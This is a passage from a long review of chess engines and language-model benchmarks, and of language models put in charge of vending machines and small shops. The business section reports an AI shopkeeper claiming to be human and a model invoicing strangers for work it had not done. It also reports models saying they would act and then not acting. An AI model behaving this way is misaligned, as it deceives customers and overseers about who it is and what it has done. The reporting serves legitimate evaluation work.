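The people who worked on PIONEER partly confirmed both accounts. Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990) reported that it usually found the strongest move, much as a strong player would. But it could take hours, and it failed in some positions, especially endgames. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* reports a colleague's recollection that Botvinnik's algorithm would organise a deep attack but miss a checkmate in two moves. When the programmers added a special rule for that, it failed to take an undefended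 piece. Botvinnik had trained very strong players, who don't need such things explained, and he may not have realised how much they were doing besides planning.

The shortage of computer time was real, and two weeks on a faster machine would hardly have been enough to fix 60,000 lines of faulty code. So the failure doesn't show that selective search can't work, but it does mean that nobody had good evidence that Botvinnik's version worked, because a person chose the positions on which it succeeded. Berliner himself had called the 1970 book magnificent and used ideas from it in his own programs.

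### Linguistic Geometry and simulated battles

Stilman later moved to the United States and developed trajectories and zones into a mathematical theory called Linguistic Geometry. It is named for its use of formal languages, sets of strings built by exact rules, to describe paths and networks of paths. The theory treats a battlefield as an abstract board, with soldiers and vehicles as pieces. Stevens, Eifert and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Training Effectiveness of Lightweight Game-based Constructive Simulation*, explain that the method constructs a strategy on this board, whereas other game programs search through a tree of moves. Stilman and an employee of his company are among the paper's co-authors.

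The best test came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had funded a system called RAID to advise commanders of small units in city fighting. RAID used Linguistic Geometry to predict enemy movements and recommend friendly ones. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. Because the test came from DARPA, it was independent of Stilman's company but not of the system's funder.

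In each pair of simulated battles, the same commander fought the same mission, once with RAID's advice and once with a staff of four experienced people. Several days separated the two battles, and the order varied. The commander had 18 four-person teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 three-person teams of insurgents. Five trained wargamers controlled the insurgents, and they didn't know whether the software or the staff was advising the commander. The score combined progress on the mission with casualties.

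The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to RAID about 24% of the time. In the second experiment, RAID averaged 75.5 points over nine pairs and the staff averaged 72.3. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%, well below the usual 95%. RAID may have been no better than the staff, but matching four experienced people would still be useful to a commander who normally has no such staff.

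RAID predicted where the enemy would go with half the staff's average error. This is the most direct evidence for Linguistic Geometry, but the conditions were very favourable. Real insurgents hide, but here both sides could see the position and strength of every unit, which Ownby and Kott themselves compare to chess.

DARPA later ran games in which the commander started with information on only 20–25% of the enemy. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report that RAID located enemy forces more accurately than the human staff. The typical error was 76 metres or less for 60% of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for the same share of the staff's. But a separate part of RAID produced these estimates, using other methods to look for concealment and deception, so they aren't evidence for Stilman's methods.

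Stevens and colleagues tested a descendant of the system at Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia. They recruited ten soldiers who had recently finished a course for captains, one of whom withdrew, and randomly assigned them to plan an attack either with the software or with traditional tools such as map boards. An army instructor graded the plans on 11 measures. The researchers concluded that the software "shows promise". Groups of four or five people are too small to support a much stronger conclusion.

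These trials provide modest evidence, but of the right kind, because they used military tasks and compared the system with people doing the same work. However, they involved at most a company of infantry. An army's commander also has to deal with supplies, allies and political aims, which RAID's trials did not include.

### Deep Blue's win and the early predictions

Botvinnik wanted to apply a method from chess to other work. Others made the bolder claim that a machine could not play master chess without something like general intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess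 and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, recall that Kasparov had easily beaten an earlier version, Deep Thought, in 1989. He won again in 1996. By 1997 the machine had 256 processors and could examine about 200 million positions a second. At that rate it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, a normal time for a tournament move. That is about 800 million times as many as De Groot's master considered.

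Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was so narrow, and could not even discuss the game it had just won. Many commentators had concluded that it was unintelligent because it searched blindly, but any explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not intelligent themselves, such as the firing of a single brain cell. People also have little idea how their own minds pick a move, so a grandmaster's impression of having considered a few lines is poor evidence of what the brain was doing.

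In McDermott's view, a system's breadth has to be tested directly, whatever method it uses. This is a good objection to inferring general reasoning from a human-like way of playing, and it would have applied to PIONEER even if the program had become champion.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, cared more about the method. Researchers had long called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which he said would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. He had made a similar complaint in an earlier draft (McCarthy, 1989), after Deep Thought beat a grandmaster using millions of times as much computation as its opponent.

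McCarthy's main objection was that programmers had given up techniques that harder problems would require. Early programs discarded unpromising moves, and one Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a similar position. People also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyse each part before considering how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs like those of 1997 would have too many moves to search deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a standard personal computer.

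This was a proposal for a restricted-condition test, which could address a question that Deep Blue left open. Deep Blue's victory disproved the claim that any machine able to beat the world champion must have general intelligence, but not the narrower claim that a machine must have general intelligence to beat the champion while examining as few positions as a person does. A counterexample would have to win without brute force. PIONEER was an attempt at such a machine, but it never played a game.

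The narrower claim may still be false. Shannon imagined a machine with a dictionary that listed the right move for every possible position. It would play perfectly without search or reasoning, since it would only look up the answer. Nobody could build it, because the dictionary would have to list about 10⁴³ positions. But a program might store a great deal of chess knowledge in a more compact form, as McDermott suspected grandmasters do when they compare a position with perhaps 10,000 they have studied. Such a program could win with very little search and still be useless at everything else. Researchers could examine this possibility properly only once neural networks had learned to play strong chess without search.

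## Chess without search by neural networks and language models

In February 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented a neural network that plays fast online chess at grandmaster level without examining any continuations. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from examples rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Deep Blue's victory left open the claim that playing top-level chess without brute force takes general intelligence. The DeepMind network tests this claim because it can only judge chess moves.

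An Elo rating estimates a chess player's strength from results against rated opponents. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Different websites and groups of players have different rating scales, so comparisons between them are rough.

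### How DeepMind trained the network

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) was first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The researchers extracted the positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a chess website. For every legal move in each position, the engine Stockfish 16 searched ahead for a twentieth of a second and estimated the player's chances of winning. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves.

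Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted its score, c, into a win percentage with the formula 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)), so a one-pawn advantage becomes 59% and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict each move's bin.

The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters, the same type of network as a language model. Its input is a position and one legal move, and its output is a probability for each bin. If it gives a 60% probability to a bin around 70% and a 40% probability to a bin around 75%, its estimate of the winning chances is 72%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, usually about 30 times, and plays the move with the highest estimate, without listing the opponent's replies.

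The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The median grandmaster's blitz rating there is about 2730, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). Memorised positions can't explain this result. Ruoss and colleagues also gave the network 10,000 puzzles, and it completely solved 95.4% of them, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. The network is something like a compressed, imperfect version of the dictionary of moves that Shannon imagined.

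The same network rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess, far below its rating against people. Taken literally, the two ratings imply that it would score 97% against itself. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people and programs on the site rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. People also resign lost games that programs would continue, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Blitz leaves human opponents only seconds to look ahead, which probably helps the network, since it doesn't search.

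The games also involved some search. Every move that led to a forced checkmate had the same label, 100%, whether the mate took three moves or five. The network's estimates therefore didn't distinguish quick wins from slow ones, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, the program ran Stockfish whenever the network's five best moves all had estimates above 99%. If Stockfish also rated them as winning, it chose among them. This happened only in won positions, but it must have saved some wins.

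### Where the search went

Stockfish had done the searching in advance. Scoring 15.3 billion moves took the equivalent of about 8,864 continuous days, or 24 years. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, puts the speed of engines like Stockfish at millions of positions per second. At just one million per second, Stockfish would have examined about 770 trillion positions to produce the training data. "Amortized" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time. Here, Stockfish did the search before the first game, and every later game benefits from it.

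Barring search during play is therefore rather like taking the calculator from a pupil who has already studied billions of answers worked out on one. The pupil can't have memorised the answers to new questions and must have learned something from the old ones, but that learning relied heavily on the calculator.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, also has a network that can play without search. It learned by playing against itself instead of from Stockfish, but its training still used search. The engine searched for good moves, and the network learned to predict the search results. A newer version of this network, playing without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2100, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

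Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which some programs played both with and without search. The table includes AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that also learned by playing itself.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, evaluation network only | None | 1992 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 |
| DeepMind's search-free network | None | 2299 |
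| Leela, evaluation network only | None | 2418 |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 |

In each simulation, the program follows a promising line a little further and evaluates the position it reaches. Adding 400 simulations per move raised Leela's rating by 440 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 93% against itself without search. This is a very small search compared with Deep Blue's, which could examine billions of positions per move. Leela's success gives some support to Botvinnik's belief in selecting moves as people do, although Leela learned what to select from its own games rather than from a master's rules.

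A network that learned from search can also find ideas that search misses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) shows a position in which the weaker side can hold out in a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break down. One of the paper's networks found the only drawing move and correctly judged the position to be level. Monroe and Chalmers say such ideas elude the best engines that rely on conventional search.

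Playing without search can still take a lot of computation. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or unit of input. DeepMind's network takes 79 tokens as input, so comparing 30 moves requires about 1.3 trillion operations. Ruoss and colleagues say that their program would do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation. Banning search is therefore a different restriction from the one McCarthy proposed.

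### Looking ahead inside the network

The program lists no continuations during play, but the network might still work some out internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the numbers for one square and see whether it still picks the same move.

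Researchers tested a chess network on tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. They replaced the network's internal numbers for one square with those from a different position. This had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when the square was one where a piece would land later in the best line. Blocking a single connection that carried information between squares also made the network much less likely to choose the right move. The network was apparently using information about later moves to choose its first.

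Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it did so varied greatly between positions. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), what the network has learned about typical good moves can override this look-ahead.

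It is still accurate to say that these networks play "without brute force". Leela's network passes each position through its 15 layers once, so it cannot examine millions of continuations one by one. But a person who thinks three moves ahead isn't using brute force either, so the phrase leaves open whether the network calculates, recognises patterns, or does some of each. Jenner and colleagues could tell only by examining the network's internals, since its rating would have been the same whichever method it used.

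### Language models without an engine

General language models are a different case, because nobody built them mainly to play chess. In August 2025, Google launched Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where they play games against each other. Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that games give a "robust signal" of models' "general problem-solving intelligence", and compared planning and adapting in a game to the thinking that science and business require. The Spectator suggested that month that chess might become a standardised test for chatbots, like the SAT, the American college admissions exam.

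Eight models played in the opening exhibition, which OpenAI's o3 won. According to the organisers' conditions for the chess benchmark, quoted by Chessdom, the models received only text and had no tools, and no software checked whether their moves were legal. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings.

Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, wrote then that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of brute force, and that this mirrors human play. Kelly's evidence was that their written reasoning mentions concepts such as pawn structure and king safety. But chess books contain many remarks about pawn structure, and a model could repeat them without choosing its moves that way. Language models don't write out millions of positions, but they can do a small search in words, such as "if I take the knight, the queen recaptures".

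The models looked much weaker in other tests from 2025. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against a program that chose its moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and a list of the legal moves. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. In an earlier version of the test, Saplin found that language models won no games.

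Many of these failures had little to do with chess, as 72% of games played by models without the reasoning training ended because the model repeatedly broke the test's instructions. Against a real engine, o3 at its low reasoning setting had a rating of about 758, slightly above an average player on the website Chess.com. Kolasani and colleagues also found that results varied widely with the format of the conversation.

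The format of the input seems to matter a good deal. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from September 2023, had a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess when Ruoss and colleagues showed it the full record of moves. It had presumably seen many such records in training. LLM Chess shows models the current board but not the earlier moves. A person can play from the board alone, but leaving out the moves may remove information that some models rely on.

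### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model might play well in positions that resemble its training data and badly elsewhere. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this with 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The first group contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, the researchers made ten random moves for each side from the starting position. For the third, they placed kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

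In March 2026, at its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash suggested illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the second group and 51.6% of the scattered ones. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Pleiss and colleagues regard this increase as their strongest evidence, because the rules for moving a bishop are the same in every position. Leela made no illegal moves, but its software can only choose among legal ones.

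These settings gave the models almost no chance to work anything out, and a blindfold player who had to name a move at once might also make mistakes. Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on the positions. They also counted badly written moves as illegal, and 14.4% of Claude's answers were badly written, so some of its errors weren't about chess.

They also tested GPT-5 with more written reasoning in autumn 2025. This cut the average loss per move by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in scattered ones. Its average move in a scattered position still lost about three pawns' worth of advantage, counting an illegal move as ten pawns. It also wrote about five times as much per scattered position as per familiar one, so it improved less for each page of reasoning. They take this as a sign that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. That reading seems strained, because the scattered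 positions almost certainly appear in no book or database, so GPT-5 was reasoning about them, although not well.

A search-free network can do better in unusual positions with the right training. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations could combine what it had learned to handle positions unlike its training data. Illegal moves are therefore a weakness of these language models rather than of playing without search.

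Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tries to avoid memorised positions by using 100 new ones from simulated games that began with six random moves by each side. Each position has one best move, according to Stockfish. When Epoch AI released the test in December 2025, no leading model got 40% right. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64% by July 2026.

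Five human players with ratings from 1700 to 2400 each tried about 20 of the puzzles. Their scores ranged from 40% to 75%, and a player rated 2035 did as well as the one rated 2400. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is within that range, but the comparison is rough because each person tried so few puzzles.

Epoch AI claims much less for chess than Google does. It says that chess has little broader significance, but that chess puzzles plausibly measure some aspects of reasoning, such as planning and spatial reasoning. The puzzles are also cheap to run. These are reasonable grounds for including chess among many tests.

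### How the newest models play

The most recent ratings come from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a website that tests new models as they appear. It gives each model the board position, the record of the game and the model's own earlier reasoning, but no chess engine. The models play each other and programs of known strength. A model that makes an illegal move gets another try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

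| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
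| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |

The newest models play like good club players. The site chessbenchllm converts Gemini 4 Carbon's rating to about 2130 on the scale of the international chess federation, where a grandmaster needs 2500. The order of the top three is uncertain because their intervals overlap. According to the site, people would probably find and exploit weaknesses that the programs miss, so the ratings may be too high for games against humans.

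In the lower rows, GPT-5.5 rated slightly below the site's random mover, whose rating is fixed at 400. Losses for illegal moves may be part of the reason. Yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, from the same generation, found the result that Gowers judged worth a chapter of a PhD thesis within a month of its release. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, now too outdated for serious work, played far better chess than GPT-5.5.

Ratings also depend on who does the testing. Bhaskar and colleagues give GPT-5.6 Sol a rating of 2071, nearly 500 points above the website's figure. Different scales can't explain the whole gap, because the two ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro are close, at 2201 and 2178. The way each test presents the game probably suits one model better than the other.

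### Queen, with and without its chess network

How well a system plays also depends on what counts as part of it. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University introduced Queen, which plays chess and explains its moves in English. They joined a small general language model, with little or no training in chess, to one of Leela's networks. The network processes the board, and extra layers pass what it computes to the language model, which writes an explanation and a move.

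The researchers first trained those extra layers on questions such as which pieces attack a given square. They then trained the system on about 15,000 positions with explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran seven rounds in which Queen learned from its own analysis. In each round, Queen explained the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position, and Queen learned to write the combined explanation directly. As with DeepMind's network, search took place during training so that the finished system would not need it. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's.

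Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) drew attention to the effect of removing Leela's network. The 514 figure comes from an experiment done before the seven rounds, so the fair comparison is with 1782, not 2697.

| Version | Rating | Puzzles without a mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Queen | 2697 | 91.6% |
| Before the seven rounds | 1782 | 73.9% |
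| Same stage, without Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Same stage, with the network but without the training on questions | 514 | 1.3% |

A rating of 514 means the system lost all 32 of its games, so it might be even weaker than that. The last row is as important as the one above it, because it shows that even with the chess network in place, Queen couldn't play until it had learned to read what the network computed. Removing either part leaves almost no ability to play, so nobody can divide the credit neatly between them.

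Leela's network rates 2987 on its own, according to Novaknown, so its expected score against Queen, the system that joins it to a language model, is 84%. Queen plays worse than the network alone but adds explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether Queen merely copies the network's choice of move. In positions with at least five almost equally good moves, Queen chose a different move from the network 54% of the time. This isn't strong evidence of independent judgement, because a tiny loss of information could change the choice in such positions.

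Stronger play also did not mean better explanations. An AI judge scored Queen's use of chess concepts at 2.76 out of 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 3.61, although Queen's playing rating was more than 600 points higher. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have favoured its own style, but it also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than Queen.

What counts as part of a system can affect its score even when the system has no specialist part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, when the surrounding software let it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. These are scores for two different systems, so anyone describing what "the model" can do has to specify which one they mean.

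### What playing without search shows

DeepMind's network plays blitz like a grandmaster but can't add two numbers, so strong play without brute force doesn't require general reasoning. Weak play doesn't show a lack of it either, since GPT-5.5 was rated 378 around the time models of its generation were starting to do research mathematics. GPT-6 Astra plays like a good club player, and OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped to solve long-standing open problems.

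This is direct evidence against inferring general reasoning from a system's method. Strong play supports that inference only if systems without general reasoning would usually play badly under the same conditions, and several such systems now play superbly. DeepMind's network isn't quite the counterexample that Deep Blue's critics wanted, because it hasn't beaten a world champion in a match. Still, it seems very unlikely that a system would need general intelligence to gain the last few hundred rating points.

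Defenders of chess as a test can reasonably reply that play without search is informative only in a system that nobody trained for the game. DeepMind's network learned from 15.3 billion scored moves, so its skill reflects those moves and its training. A system that had read only the rules would have to work out for itself why it should protect its king. Google makes a similar argument when it concedes that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every language model but adds that language models aren't built to specialise in any game.

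The reply is right in principle, but today's language models don't clearly meet its condition. Chess games and puzzles are all over the internet, and *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) says that models have almost certainly seen the standard notations in training. Some developers may also train their models on chess deliberately. Even a small amount of such training can help a lot. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that extra chess training brought a model with 8 billion parameters close to much larger reasoning models. When OpenAI's models went from 378 to 1587 between April and July 2026, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had become better at reasoning in general or had just learned more chess.

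The reply also makes the absence of search much less important. A system that met a new game, realised that it needed to look ahead and wrote its own program to do so would show a good deal of reasoning, as o4-mini did when it tested its plan for the river-crossing puzzle. The game does need to be new to the system, which makes chess a poor choice.

Epoch AI tested AI systems on Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game that can take people dozens of games to master. It gave them the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and had them play 10 or 30 games, aiming to score as highly as possible in the last fifth. The systems didn't improve with practice. But GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which also uses unfamiliar games, so even games that are new to a system can give opposite impressions of how well it reasons.

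## Language models put in charge of a small business

Researchers can test the claim that a system which reasons well could run a business by giving the system a business, which makes it easier to test than most claims about reasoning. Since 2025 several companies have done this with language models, first in simulation and then with real shops and money. These models had to manage a whole business, though a tiny one, whereas Botvinnik's repair schedules covered one small task in an economy.

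These trials also lift most of the usual exam restrictions. The models can search the web, keep notes and use software, so a lack of basic tools such as a calculator can't explain their failures.

### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, which tests how AI systems behave when they work on their own. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and directs a second AI agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real firms. A formula determines what customers buy, based on the price, the weather, the day of the week and the season.

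Each task is easy, but doing them all for months is hard. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model had access to only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save information in a notepad and two databases. Its score was its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 over five runs. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person tried the task for five hours, without preparation, and finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 without a sale, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. The spread matters as much as the average because someone who owns one vending machine gets only one run.

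The comparison with the human player is rough. That player got through 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling until day 102 on average, so the totals overstate Sonnet's lead. There was also only one player, so the comparison doesn't show how much people's results vary, although this player thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played.

### Larger balances in the second version

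Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and scores a model only on the money it has in the bank at the end. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat the model, and customers may demand refunds. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

Newer models do much better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that successive versions of xAI's model Grok went from $35 to $10,537. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest average in November 2026, $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6 Astra had $15,515, and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628.

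These scores could still be much higher. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, and the best model made about a quarter of that. However, the only human score in the original study was far lower than this estimate.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested the same job in a real office. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for the company's staff in San Francisco, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It could also search the web, keep notes and message customers on Slack (Willison, *Project Vend*).

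The Decoder reported that Claudius lost money by selling goods below cost and giving discounts. Employees persuaded it to stock tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy metal blocks, and it sold them at a substantial loss. After one employee questioned the point of a staff discount when about 99% of customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

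Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the next phase, in which the company used newer Claude models, gave the shopkeeper better tools for tracking stock and costs, and added another AI agent as its manager. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop did better, which suggests that some of the early losses came from a lack of ordinary business procedures.

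Anthropic's staff were hardly typical customers, since they knew they were dealing with an AI model and enjoyed testing it, but any business open to the public may meet people like that. *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded another AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock and bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs had set up that machine too.

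### Shops, a café and online businesses in 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs gave AI agents bigger businesses. It leased a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. According to Slashdot's summary, by September the shop was losing money fast and a visiting journalist found no customers. The rent alone is $90,000 a year, and new shops run by people often lose money at first, so the loss is hard to interpret without a similar shop for comparison.

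Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers without help. Business boomed in the first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), though the novelty of an AI-run café may have attracted some customers. Mona also ordered unsuitable supplies, including 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

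Two other experiments had models start businesses from scratch. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The researchers immediately cancelled the invoices.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, three of the newest models each founded five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the totals. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first because it had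 the smallest loss, $89 per business.

A model that had spent nothing would have beaten all three, so the ranking is weak evidence of which one is best at business. Three days is also a very short time to found a company and make a profit. No human founders took part, but most would probably have lost money too. Fable's record does show that a current model can think of a product, advertise it and find paying customers.

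### Failures that an exam would miss

Some of these were failures of reasoning. In the original Vending-Bench, models often saw a delivery date in an email and sent the second agent to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later, but in its worst run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that it was still paying $2 a day, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Here a wrong assumption affected every later decision, whereas in an exam it usually loses marks on only one question.

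Forgetting caused other problems. Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it wrote, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

Limited memory doesn't explain most of the breakdowns in the simulation. Sonnet's 30,000-token window was full by day 51 on average, about 50 days before its sales stopped. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the window filled and the day sales ended. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window.

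Many models stopped doing the work. In one run, o3-mini wrote that it would move on to the next day but didn't issue the command, and it failed to use its tools correctly for about 1,300 messages. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to wait for the next day instead of working. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, a model called Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 of its 72 hours. Andon Labs reports that the best models now work at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, so this weakness seems to be shrinking.

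Selling tungsten cubes at a loss and giving away stock are another kind of failure. A model could explain perfectly why a shop shouldn't sell below cost and still do it when a customer asked nicely, perhaps because developers train these models to be helpful. Exams and chess games don't test whether a model can refuse a customer who pleads for a discount.

The kind of failure isn't always clear. When Claudius brought back its discounts, it may have forgotten its decision to end them or given in to customers. Still, most of these failures are compatible with good reasoning, because a manager also has to remember decisions, persist and refuse requests. This makes it harder to infer practical performance from general reasoning.

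### Business results beside exam and chess scores

Eight models have a Vending-Bench 2 balance and either a score on Humanity's Last Exam or a rating from the chess website that tests new models. The exam scores are from runs in which the models could use tools.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 balance | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – | 2243 |
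| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 57.2% | 1996 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 63.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 74.2% | 1867 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – | 1587 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 67.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | – | 378 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 65.6% | – |

Among the five models with an exam score, the one with the lowest score made the most money. The rank correlation between exam score and money made is −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. If the two were unrelated, five models would show a correlation at least this negative about one time in six. Without GPT-6 Astra, the correlation is −0.2. These results don't support the idea that exam scores predict business results, but five models are far too few to show that the two are unrelated.

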